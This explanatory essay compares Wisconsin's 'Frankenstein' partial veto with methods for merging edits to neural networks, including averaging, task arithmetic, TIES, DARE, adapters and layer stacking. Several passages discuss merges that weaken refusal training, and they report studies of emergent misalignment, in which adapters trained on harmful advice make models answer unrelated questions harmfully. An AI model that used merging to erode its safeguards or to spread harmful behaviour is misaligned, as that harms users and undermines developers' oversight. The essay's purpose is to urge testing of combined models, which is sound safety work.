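# The Frankenstein veto and the combining of edits to neural networks

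## What was the Frankenstein veto, and what is the warning for neural networks?

The Frankenstein veto let Wisconsin governors rewrite spending bills by deleting words. They struck out words across several sentences so that the remaining words formed a new sentence, which became law although the legislature had never voted on it. Voters banned the practice in 2008. Engineers do something similar in one respect with neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. They make separate changes to a network, check each one, and then combine them in a single network. The veto suggests a warning about combining them.

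The best-known case dates from 2005, when the legislature sent Governor Jim Doyle a two-year budget. Doyle kept 20 of the 752 words in its transport provisions. Those words formed a sentence that moved $427 million from the transportation fund to the general fund, where the money went to public schools. *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019), a study from the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, describes the case.

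The original provisions had little to do with schools or with one another. In the act, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, subsection 4f of section 9148 concerns the transport department's next budget request and the debt on a freeway interchange. Subsection 4w sets out a procedure for releasing passenger rail money. Subsections 5f and 5g provide grants, one to the village of Oregon for streetscaping and one to Chippewa County for a pedestrian railway crossing and a ramp. Doyle listed all four in his veto message, which the legislature also publishes, and his reasons included school funding and property tax relief. The legislature had agreed to take a smaller sum, $268,058,100, out of the transportation fund, but for a health care fund.

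Pew, an American research organisation, reported that Doyle struck out 752 words, whereas the Bureau's figure is for the whole passage. A count of 272 words also circulates. The four subsections contain between 740 and 805 words, depending on how one counts strings such as "20.395 (2) (cr)", so the act's text is consistent with 752 but not 272.

The online act does not mark the cuts, but deletion cannot change the order of words, so a reader can work out roughly what Doyle did. In the four subsections, "general" occurs only once, in "general obligation bonds", and "transportation fund" occurs only once, in a clause against letting that fund fall below zero. One 20-word reconstruction that fits the order is "the department of transportation shall transfer to the general fund from the transportation fund in the 2005-07 fiscal biennium $427,000,000".

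The sum appears nowhere in the four subsections either. A 2007 column in The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, traced its nine digits to five separate figures, with the 2 and the 7 coming from the budget years, 2005-07, and the first two zeros from the statute numbers 20.395 and 85.026. In the act, the Oregon grant of $484,000 comes just before those figures and has a 4 that could begin the number, while the Chippewa grant of $80,000 comes just after them and has four zeros that could finish it. The online text has an odd gap after that 4. According to Pew, angry legislators named the result after Frankenstein.

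### How "part" came to reach further than "item"

Doyle's power, which lawyers call the partial veto, came from an amendment to the state constitution that voters ratified on 4 November 1930, by 252,655 votes to 153,703. The amendment lets the governor approve an appropriation bill, which authorises spending, "in whole or in part", and the approved part becomes law.

Wisconsin's partial veto was a response to omnibus bills. Before 1911, the legislature passed the state budget as separate bills for different agencies, so a governor could veto one and leave the others alone. Then legislators began to combine them. *The Wisconsin Partial Veto* (Burke, 1989) quotes Governor Francis McGovern's 1913 complaint that he had to either sign bills he thought defective or reject the good parts along with the bad. According to Ballotpedia's *How Wisconsin's partial veto power has evolved through 95 years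 of ballot measures* (2025), Senator Thomas Duncan, who sponsored the amendment in 1929, similarly argued that with all spending in one bill, a governor could block a bad part only by vetoing everything.

Most states addressed this problem with an item veto, which lets the governor strike an item, roughly a sum of money for a stated purpose, and leave the rest of the bill as written. In some states the governor may also reduce the sum. *The Cheese Stands Alone* (LeRoy, 2021) reports that 37 states had such a veto when Wisconsin adopted its amendment. Champagne and colleagues put the number at 44 when they were writing.

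Wisconsin's legislators probably also wanted a veto over single items. Senator William Titus, who introduced the resolution in 1927, had asked the drafting office for one "to allow the Governor to veto items in appropriation bills". Most public discussion before the vote was also about single items. But the resolution used the word "part", and Champagne and colleagues found nothing in the drafting record to explain why.

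The choice of "part" over "item" began to matter in 1935, after Governor Philip La Follette signed an emergency relief bill but struck the provisions on how officials were to distribute the money. La Follette had campaigned against the veto amendment in 1930 because he thought it smacked of dictatorship, but he became the first governor to use it. A telephone company sued as a taxpayer and argued, among other things, that he could strike only appropriations. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the choice of "part" was deliberate and gave the word its ordinary dictionary meaning, which covers any piece of a thing. The court required only that what remained be a complete and workable law.

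LeRoy argues that the court misread the amendment, and the evidence from 1927 about what legislators intended is hard to dismiss. The amendment's wording, however, supported the court. Only two years before Titus's resolution, the state senate had rejected a text containing the phrase "items or parts of items", so everyone involved knew the usual term. Later courts built on the 1935 reading.

For about forty years, governors made little use of this latitude. In 1973 Governor Patrick Lucey reduced a $25 million authorisation for highway bonds to $5 million by striking the digit 2. Two years later he struck the word "not" from "not less than 50%" in a provision on tourism advertising, which turned a minimum into a maximum. In both cases, deleting a single digit or word changed the meaning of the text but left it reading smoothly.

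### How a governor strikes a bill

After the legislature passes a spending bill, the governor can cross out any word or digit of new text to keep it from becoming law. The governor may also replace an appropriation with a smaller figure, as Doyle did in 2005 when he wrote in $0 for the passenger rail money. The deleted parts go back to the legislature, which can restore them only by a two-thirds vote in each house. Burke points out that 12 of the 33 senators are therefore enough to keep a partial veto in place. When LeRoy wrote, the legislature had not overridden a veto in 35 years.

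An invented bill of two sentences shows how deletion can make a new law:

> The department shall repair bridges. The board may study whether to fund schools.

The governor strikes out the middle:

> The department shall ~~repair bridges. The board may study whether to~~ fund schools.

Legislators passed one sentence requiring a department to repair bridges and another allowing a board to study paying for schools. After the veto, the law reads "The department shall fund schools." Legislators approved all five words in that order, but "The department shall" comes from the first sentence and "fund schools" from the second. The board's permission to study school funding has become the department's duty to provide it, and the requirement to repair bridges is gone.

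A longer bill gives the governor far more possible texts to choose from. There are 2<sup>13</sup> − 1 = 8,191 ways to keep at least one word of this 13-word bill, and nearly all of them produce gibberish. There are about 10<sup>39</sup> ways to keep 20 words out of 752. Legislators vote only on the full text and could not examine all the other versions.

### Weights, base models and edits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of multiplication and addition. In a language model, the input list represents a piece of text, and the output list gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what it does, mostly the ones it multiplies by.

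Suppose a single unit of a network has inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1. Its total is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5. Under a common rule, a unit with a negative total passes on 0, so this one contributes nothing to the next step. If an engineer changes the second weight to −0.5, the total becomes +0.5 and the unit passes that on. A language model has billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand. A training program compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and after each batch it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

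Engineers usually start with an existing network, called the base model, and change it. Many researchers reserve that term for a model trained only to predict text, but a finished chatbot can also serve as the base. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a narrower set of examples, such as several thousand medical questions with good answers. Fine-tuning often changes a very large number of weights by a small amount each.

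Developers also use fine-tuning to train models to refuse harmful requests. The training examples pair dangerous questions with polite refusals, and the model learns, imperfectly, to refuse dangerous questions that were not among the examples. Some companies also put separate filters around their models. But refusal itself depends on the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so a later change made for another purpose can disturb it.

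An edit is any deliberate change to a model's weights. Examples include fine-tuning, directly correcting a few weights to alter a single fact in the model's answers, and deleting weights to make the model smaller. If θ is the list of all the base model's weights, an edit is a list Δ of the same length that holds the change to each weight. The edited model is θ + Δ.

Since edits are lists of numbers, engineers can add them together. Suppose one team fine-tunes a model for mathematics (edit Δ<sub>1</sub>) and another fine-tunes the same base model for Japanese (edit Δ<sub>2</sub>). Someone who wants both skills could train a new model on both sets of examples, but this takes computing power, and the examples may be private. Computing θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>, the simplest of several methods of merging models, takes much less computing power. Engineers also combine edits over time,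 such as when they correct a model in January and correct it again in March. Edits like these can always be added, but that doesn't guarantee that the new model will be good at both mathematics and Japanese, or that it will still decline the requests that the base model declined.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The warning that the veto suggests comes in two strengths, and evidence can count for or against each.

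The weak claim is that approval of the parts does not amount to approval of the whole. A developer tests an edited network on problems it should now be able to solve and on some harmful requests it should refuse, and accepts the edit if the answers are satisfactory. Because an edit Δ<sub>1</sub> cannot be run by itself, the developer tests θ + Δ<sub>1</sub>, the base model with only that edit. Good results for θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> and for θ + Δ<sub>2</sub> are therefore results for two separate models, and neither test covered θ + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>, the model with both edits.

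For statutes, the invented bill is enough to prove the weak claim. For networks, the claim would fail if engineers had a dependable rule for predicting the combined model's behaviour from that of the separately edited models. Without such a rule, the number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of edits. A team that has tested ten edits separately has tested none of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. The claim would still be true if all 1,013 turned out to be harmless, and it supports only the advice to test the combined model before relying on it.

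The strong claim is that combining edits often creates behaviour that none of the edits produces alone. An engineer who accepts this has reason to expect trouble from a merge, and perhaps to avoid merging when the stakes are high. The strong claim is also much harder to establish.

Doyle's veto does little to support the word "often", because memorable cases are poor evidence of frequency. By a count that LeRoy cites, governors had used the partial veto on 2,560 items in Wisconsin budget bills since 1985, and few of those cuts were given a nickname. Doyle was also deliberately looking for his sentence, whereas an engineer who merges two models usually hopes for no surprises. To show that something happens often in networks, researchers have to report on many combinations, including those in which nothing went wrong.

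To show that a behavior was "in none of them," experimenters also need to test each edit alone, at the strength it had in the mixture, and compare the results with those of the combined model. Suppose the combined model gives instructions that the base model would have withheld. One of the edits may have been enough to cause this alone, in which case combining them created nothing new. Or the merging method may have scaled down the edit that strengthened refusal, weakening a wanted habit without creating a new one.

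## How are edits to a neural network combined?

How strongly each edit is applied in a combined model depends on how engineers combine the edits, and some methods leave out parts of an edit. These methods are called model merging. They build one model from the weights of several, usually without further training. Most work weight by weight, so the models need the same layout, and they work best when all the models come from the same base model.

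Two invented edits of five numbers each are enough to show most of the methods:

> Δ<sub>1</sub> = (6, 4, −3, 1, −1)
>
> Δ<sub>2</sub> = (2, −5, 1, 3, 1)

The numbers in real edits are much smaller. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights of the models. For two models built from the same base θ, the average is θ + ½Δ<sub>1</sub> + ½Δ<sub>2</sub>, so each edit is applied at half strength. In the example, the combined edit is (4, −0.5, −1, 2, 0).

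Averaging can fail badly without a shared base, because the order of units in a network trained from scratch is arbitrary. Suppose a small network has two units with input weights 2 and −2, and its output adds 1 times the first unit to 3 times the second. For an input of 1, the units pass on 2 and 0, and the output is 2. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same output for every input. But averaging the two networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the output is always 0.

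Fine-tuned models mostly avoid this problem because the base model has already settled which unit does what, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. Their survey also gives a limit on the damage that averaging can do. Let ℒ be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Then

> ℒ(average model) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>‖²

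where ‖θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights and L is a cap on how sharply the loss curves. Models fine-tuned from one base lie close together, which keeps the right-hand side small. The limit applies only to the loss that someone has measured, however. If the loss comes from mathematics questions, the formula gives no assurance about refusals.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested averaging on 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They had fine-tuned all 72 to classify the same photographs, with different training settings. The best single version classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, and the model made by averaging all 72 classified 79.97% correctly. On five harder sets of images, the averaged model did better, with 51.45% correct against 47.83% for the best single version.

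They then tried a more selective recipe, the "greedy soup". It starts with the best version and adds the others one at a time, keeping each only if the averaged model does no worse on a separate set of images. This raised accuracy to 81.03% on the ordinary test and 50.75% on the harder ones. The recipe follows the advice that comes with the weak claim, since it tests each combination before accepting it, but it tests only for accuracy.

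Averaging two vectors of the same length that point in different directions also gives a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71 instead of 1. A variant called spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) keeps the length at 1 by following an arc between the two vectors, which gives about (0.71, 0.71) at the halfway point.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

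Engineers can also choose the strength of each edit. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtracted those of its base model and called the difference a task vector. A task vector is therefore an edit made by fine-tuning. To combine two, they computed

> θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + λ(Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>)

and chose the scale λ by trying several values on held-out examples. With λ = 1, the combined edit in the example is (8, −1, −2, 4, 0). With λ = 0.5 it is the plain average again. Both edits make a large change to the second weight, but in opposite directions, so hardly anything remains of either.

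Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs. When they added two task vectors, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that the two specialised models had on their own tasks. When they added all eight, the best model kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a task vector is a simple form of unlearning, which means removing knowledge or an ability from a model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. They also combined addition and subtraction to build a model that judges the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples. They took a task vector for judging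 Amazon reviews, added one for Yelp's general style of text and subtracted one for Amazon's. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, while training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%.

They suggested that adding works so well because task vectors are usually close to perpendicular. To check this for two lists, one calculates their cosine by multiplying the corresponding numbers, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular lists, 1 for lists that point the same way, and about −0.18 for the two example edits. Perpendicular edits can still affect each other's results, because later layers of a network work on what earlier layers produce.

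### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which averaging weakens edits. An important change in one model shrinks when engineers average it with an unimportant change in another, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim each edit by keeping its largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
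3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

The usual recipe keeps the largest 20% of changes, but this would leave one number in each example edit. Keeping three of the five shows more of what happens:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ<sub>1</sub> after trimming | 6 | 4 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Δ<sub>2</sub> after trimming | 2 | −5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
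| Sign of the total | + | − | − | + | none |
| TIES result | 4 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plain sum, for comparison | 8 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The difference is clearest in the second weight. Plain addition gives −1, which is close to no change. TIES drops the 4 from Δ<sub>1</sub> and applies the −5 from Δ<sub>2</sub> in full. If the 4 mattered for mathematics, the model may lose some mathematical ability. Engineers can multiply the combined edit by a scale λ before adding it to the base model, as in task arithmetic.

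Yadav and colleagues found across eleven tasks that models trimmed to the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones. They tested each trimmed model on the task it was trained for, so the result does not show that the discarded 80% had no other effects.

Merging fine-tuned copies of the language model T5-large gave an average score of 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with task arithmetic. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. On the smaller T5-base, TIES scored lower than task arithmetic, 69.7 to 73.2, when Yadav and colleagues used fixed settings for both methods.

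### DARE

Yu and colleagues proposed DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It sets each number in an edit to zero with probability p, then multiplies the remaining numbers by 1/(1 − p). Engineers apply DARE to each edit and then combine the edits by another method, such as addition.

With p = 0.5, a coin toss decides the fate of each number and the survivors double. Suppose the second and third numbers of Δ<sub>1</sub> survive, along with the first, third and fourth of Δ<sub>2</sub>:

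> Δ<sub>1</sub> becomes (0, 8, −6, 0, 0)
>
> Δ<sub>2</sub> becomes (4, 0, 2, 6, 0)
>
> Their sum is (4, 8, −4, 6, 0)

This result is quite different from the plain sum, which was (8, −1, −2, 4, 0), and its second number has the opposite sign. Other tosses would have given other results. The second number was equally likely to be 0, 8, −10 or −2, and the average of those is −1, as in the plain sum.

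A unit adds up many weights multiplied by their inputs. Dropping some of the changes to those weights at random and scaling up the rest leaves the expected total the same, because each change is kept less often but has a larger effect when it is. Any one draw can still give a total that is too high or too low, but the errors tend to cancel when there are many terms. If a unit adds up 10,000 equal contributions, dropping 90% of them at random and rescaling the rest typically shifts the total by about 3%. With five contributions, the typical error would be larger than the total.

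Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90% of an edit without much loss, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. The method also stopped working for models whose weights had moved by around 0.03 during long further training.

More elaborate methods do not always beat averaging. In *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues merged a medical model with a chat model built on the same base. A weighted average and a SLERP merge each outscored both original models on all six tests, three medical and three general. A merge that combined DARE with TIES scored below the better original on all six. These results cover only one pair of models, and other settings might have changed the order.

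### Adapters: adding products or adding factors

Many engineers never store a full list of changes. They use an adapter, a small edit stored as two thin matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common design, known as low-rank adaptation. The weights in a layer form a grid W with d rows and k columns. The engineers leave W as it is and train a tall matrix B, with d rows and r columns, and a wide matrix A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then uses

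> W + BA

usually with a fixed scale on BA. The number r, called the rank, is small. In GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a single grid of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304 numbers. Applying such adapters to two kinds of grid in each layer cut the size of a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so Hu and colleagues could keep one base model and many adapters.

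With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Suppose one adapter has B<sub>1</sub> = (2, 1) and A<sub>1</sub> = (1, 3). Multiplying each number in B<sub>1</sub> by each number in A<sub>1</sub> gives the adapter's change, which adds 2 and 6 to the first row of the grid and 1 and 3 to the second. A second adapter has B<sub>2</sub> = (1, −1) and A<sub>2</sub> = (2, 0), so it adds 2 and 0 to the first row and −2 and 0 to the second.

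An engineer can combine the adapters in two ways:

| Method | Formula | Change to row 1 | Change to row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the products | B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub> | 4, 6 | −1, 3 |
| Adding the factors | (B<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>)(A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>) | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |

Adding the products is the same as adding two ordinary edits. Adding the factors also multiplies each adapter's B by the other's A, which creates changes that belong to neither adapter. However, *Latent Merger* (2026) notes that adding the factors keeps the rank the same, so the combined adapter takes no more storage than one of the originals. The sum of the products usually needs a higher rank, unless engineers compress it.

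*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a merge of products, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes merging factors as its default. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging factors typically lowered average performance by more than 10%.

Some of the loss from merging factors can come from scaling them incorrectly. If an engineer merges two adapters by halving both factors of each, the product B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> has a quarter of its original strength, whereas averaging the products would leave it with half. With N adapters, its strength is 1/N² instead of 1/N. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in *Mostly Reading*. They had trained a separate adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles and were merging up to 32 at a time. As they merged more, performance fell smoothly from 82% of the single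 adapters' score to 62%, and they attributed the drop to merging itself. When they instead multiplied each factor by 1/√N, which restores the strength to 1/N, the decline disappeared.

The mistake is an example of dilution, the weakening of a wanted behaviour because an edit is applied at reduced strength. Nothing crashed, and the results looked orderly enough that Pulici and colleagues had been ready to report them. The error was in their own code, since the library they used, PEFT, applied the correct scale.

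### Stacking layers

Another approach keeps the weights unchanged and rearranges the layers, the successive steps through which a network processes its input. An engineer takes blocks of layers from two or more models and joins them end to end. Goddard and colleagues report that people online call this "FrankenMerging", and hobbyists call the result a frankenmerge.

Joining layers from two networks can give a wrong result even when both networks work. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 10 in its first layer and divides by 10 in its second, while another multiplies by 2 and then divides by 2. Both return the input unchanged, but a network made from the first layer of the first and the second layer of the other multiplies its input by 5. Models fine-tuned from the same base differ much less in how they represent things between layers, so joins between them tend to work better.

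The best-known frankenmerge is Goliath-120B, released on 10 November 2023 according to OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023). *Goliath 120B*, by its maker alpindale, lists nine ranges of layers taken alternately from Xwin and Euryale, two 80-layer fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2. The first range is Xwin's first 16 layers. The next starts at Euryale's ninth layer, so the text goes through a similar stretch of processing again. The pattern continues to Xwin's last layer. If the end number of each range is excluded, Goliath has 137 layers, 76 from Xwin and 61 from Euryale. It has 118 billion weights.

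Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, used stacking more cautiously at the South Korean company Upstage. They copied a 32-layer model that had Mistral 7B's weights, removed the last eight layers of the original and the first eight of the copy, and joined the two into a 48-layer model. Layer 24 now fed into layer 9, a smaller jump than the one from layer 32 to layer 1 that stacking two whole copies would have produced. Even so, the new model did worse than the original until they trained it further. After that training, SOLAR averaged 66.04 on six standard tests, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B.

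### Which methods resemble the veto

The Frankenstein veto deleted words, left the surviving words unchanged and joined pieces of separate sentences into a new one. Judged by those features, the methods rank as follows, from most to least alike:

| Method | What it leaves out | Do surviving numbers keep their values? | What it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking layers | Some layers | Yes | Blocks of layers |
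| Adding adapter factors | Nothing | No | One adapter's B and another's A |
| TIES-Merging | Small changes and those with the losing sign | Some do | Selected changes |
| DARE | Changes chosen at random | No, they are scaled up | Random samples of the edits |
| Averaging and task arithmetic | Nothing | No, where edits overlap | Whole edits |

Adding whole edits to one model is more like passing an omnibus bill, in which legislators combine complete measures, than like using the Frankenstein veto. The partial veto was meant to control such bills. The likeness is loose, since the measures in a bill remain separate while edits to the same weight add up to a new number.

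DARE deletes parts of each edit without comparing the edits, and on average it gives the same result as adding them whole. TIES is closer to the veto because what it deletes from one edit depends on the other. Adding adapter factors deletes nothing, but it creates the kind of join seen in the invented bill, where "The department shall" from one sentence was joined to "fund schools" from another. Stacking leaves whole blocks of weights unchanged and creates something new where they join. But Goliath, a stacked model, also repeats and goes back over material, which a governor could not do by deleting words.

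A newer type of merge, described in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), would also rank near the top. It takes each weight unchanged from one of two models, much as a governor keeps or strikes each word. In merges made with task arithmetic and TIES, by contrast, the researchers found that more than 80% of the weights matched neither original model.

The ranking measures how closely each method resembles the veto, and a method that ranks low can still fail badly. Lin and colleagues merged a model trained for mathematics with one trained for science. The two originals scored 95.42% and 96.02% on a test of school mathematics problems. Merging them by task arithmetic, which adds whole edits and is the method least like the veto, cut the score to 26.57%, and the TIES merge scored 24.39%. Models merged with these and similar methods also often got stuck repeating themselves.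 Lin and colleagues were proposing a rival method and ran the older ones at standard settings, so careful tuning might have reduced the damage.

### Who merges models, and why

Merging has moved from hobbyists' experiments into commercial development. Song and Zheng, who work on language models at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describe it as a mainstream part of building them. The chip maker NVIDIA tells developers that merging can save resources or improve performance on particular tasks. Merging was already common by 2024 on public sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face. Goddard and colleagues reported that their free merging software, MergeKit, had helped produce thousands of models. The software can run on a laptop without a graphics processor.

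Much of the appeal of merging is that it requires no new training and the merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals, except when engineers stack layers. Merging can also improve quality. At Upstage, Kim and colleagues averaged two versions of SOLAR trained on different sets of instructions. The originals scored 64.14 and 64.75 on school mathematics problems, and the averaged model scored 66.57.

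Developers also merge models during training. Song and Zheng describe work that combined saved versions of models with around 100 billion weights, including versions that developers would otherwise have thrown away. Merging can also tailor a model to a person, and the method in *The Missing Coefficients* uses that person's choices between pairs of answers to estimate how much of each specialised model to include. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* covers merging adapters for models that grade other models' answers.

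For storing facts, though, merging can be a poor substitute for training. Pulici and colleagues tested their adapters with and without giving the model the relevant Wikipedia article. When they merged 16 or more adapters and supplied the article, the merged adapters kept 87% to 89% of the individual adapters' advantage over the base model. But an adapter trained on a different article kept 82%, so most of that advantage came from a general skill at finding answers in a text. Without the article, the merged adapters kept only 12% to 16% of the advantage, too little to distinguish from none. A single adapter trained on all the articles kept 94%, but engineers would have to retrain it whenever the collection changed.

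## How can two edits together do what neither does alone?

When a combined model does something unintended, the cause may be an inherited effect, which comes from one edit alone and would have shown up in a test of that edit by itself. Another possible cause is dilution, in which merging scales down or partly cancels an edit that supported a wanted behaviour. A third is interaction, in which two edits together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Only interaction matches the Frankenstein veto, which can join "The department shall" and "fund schools" to form a duty that neither original sentence imposed.

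Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, give a clear case of an inherited effect. They used two adapters that other researchers had trained, one on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. A model with either adapter also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. When they merged the two adapters in various proportions, the merged models kept 83% to 96% of the side effect. The merge did not create this effect, although someone who tested only a merged model might think it did.

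Merging the medical adapter with a harmless one weakened the side effect, just as dilution weakens wanted behaviour. In an equal mix, 1% or less of the side effect remained. The bad medical advice faded more slowly. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, one model kept 10% of the side effect and 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who checked only for the side effect could miss the medical harm.

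### Measuring an interaction

Let w stand for the base model's weights (θ in the formulas above) and s and t for two edits. Let b be a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. The interaction is

> I = b(w + s + t) − b(w + s) − b(w + t) + b(w)

Suppose the base model answers 2% of harmful requests, edit s raises this to 5%, and edit t raises it to 4%. Adding the two increases to the base score gives a predicted 7% for the combined model. If the combined model answers 7%, I is 0 and the model has inherited both increases. If it answers 30%, I is 23 percentage points.

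The formula requires scores for four models, with each edit at the strength it had in the merge. Few experiments report all four. Lin and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a science model, and the merge's score on school mathematics fell to 26.57%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, however, the merge scored 75.26%, while the original two models scored 48.18% and 61.11%. This improvement may be the sum of the two edits' separate gains rather than a new ability produced by their interaction. If the base model had scored 30%, adding gains of about 18 and 31 points would give 79%, which is higher than the merge's score.

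The missing base score matters less for the fall in school mathematics. If the merge applied both edits in full, the additive prediction is 95.42 + 96.02 minus the base score. The base score can't exceed 100, so the prediction is at least 91.44%. The merged model scored about 65 points below that minimum. If the merge scaled the edits down, the calculation would need scores from testing each scaled edit separately.

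Interactions can also be useful. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes merging a finance model with a mathematics model. One question asked for the change in a company's investments from −$46 million to $20 million. The finance model misread the earlier figure and answered 5, and the mathematics model wrote about unrelated things. The merged model found both figures and answered 66, apparently by combining one model's skill at reading documents with the other's skill at calculation. The researchers picked this question as a success story, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

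A behaviour score can also show an interaction when nothing inside the network has interacted. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal total is above 0, and each of two edits lowers that total by 2:

| Model | Internal total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Refuses |
| Base with s | 1 | Refuses |
| Base with t | 1 | Refuses |
| Base with both | −1 | Answers |

The two edits' changes to the total add up exactly, so the interaction for the total is 0. But the response changes only when both edits are present, and a developer who tested each edit separately would see the model refuse both times. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to say which quantity they measured.

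### A network with two weights

Interactions can also arise without a threshold. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, so its output is v × u × x. In the base model both weights are 0. Edit s sets u to 1, and edit t sets v to 1.

| Model | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with t | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both edits added | 1 | 1 | x |
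| Average of the two edited models | ½ | ½ | x/4 |

The interaction is x − 0 − 0 + 0 = x, which is the whole output. No test of either edited model on this output could have revealed the interaction, because each model gives 0 for every input. The edits change different weights, so they are perpendicular, and TIES would have no sign conflicts to resolve.

Ordinary training would not make either change to affect this output, because moving u has no effect on it while v is 0, and moving v has no effect while u is 0. In a real network, one edit would have to change u and another would have to change v, each for some other purpose. Doyle, by contrast, chose his words so that they would fit together.

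The same calculation works approximately for any network whose score changes smoothly. Close to the base model,

> b(w + s) ≈ b(w) + g·s + ½ s·H·s

Here g lists how steeply the score rises with each weight, and g·s is the sum of each slope times the change to that weight. H is a grid of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. s·H·s is the sum of each entry times the changes that s makes to weights i and j.

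Put this approximation into the formula for I. The four copies of b(w) cancel, and so do the slopes, because g·(s + t) − g·s − g·t = 0. The remaining terms are

> ½ (s + t)·H·(s + t) − ½ s·H·s − ½ t·H·t = s·H·t

To second order, then, I = s·H·t. In the two-weight network, the slope for u is v × x, which rises by x when v rises by 1. H therefore has x in its two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. This gives s·H·t = x, which agrees with the table.

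The terms s·H·s and t·H·t have dropped out, so an edit's own effect can be strongly curved even if the edit doesn't interact with another. If the output were u² + v², doubling an edit would quadruple its effect, but the combined effect of an edit to u and an edit to v would still be exactly the sum of their separate effects.

The result also explains why merging often works close to the base model. Halving both edits halves their first-order effects but leaves only a quarter of the interaction, which is why the averaged model gives x/4. At a tenth of full strength, the first-order effects are a tenth as large and the interaction is a hundredth as large. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so the first-order effects can easily outweigh the interaction. But the interaction can still be large when each change is small, because s·H·t adds up contributions from every pair of weights,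 and a model with a billion weights has about 10<sup>18</sup> pairs.

### Joining halves of two adapters

An adapter also works in two steps. Its matrix A takes numbers from a layer's input, and its matrix B turns them into a change to the layer's output. Suppose two adapters of rank 1 have

> B<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and A<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0)
>
> B<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1) and A<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1)

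where each B is a column and each A is a row. The first adapter copies the first input number to the first output, and the second copies the second input number to the second output.

| Method | Row 1 of the change | Row 2 of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the products, B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub> | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Adding the factors, (B<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>)(A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

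Adding the products gives the identity matrix, which keeps the two adapters' effects separate and, for an input of (5, 0), adds (5, 0) to the layer's output. Adding the factors before multiplying them gives a matrix of ones, which adds (5, 5) for the same input.

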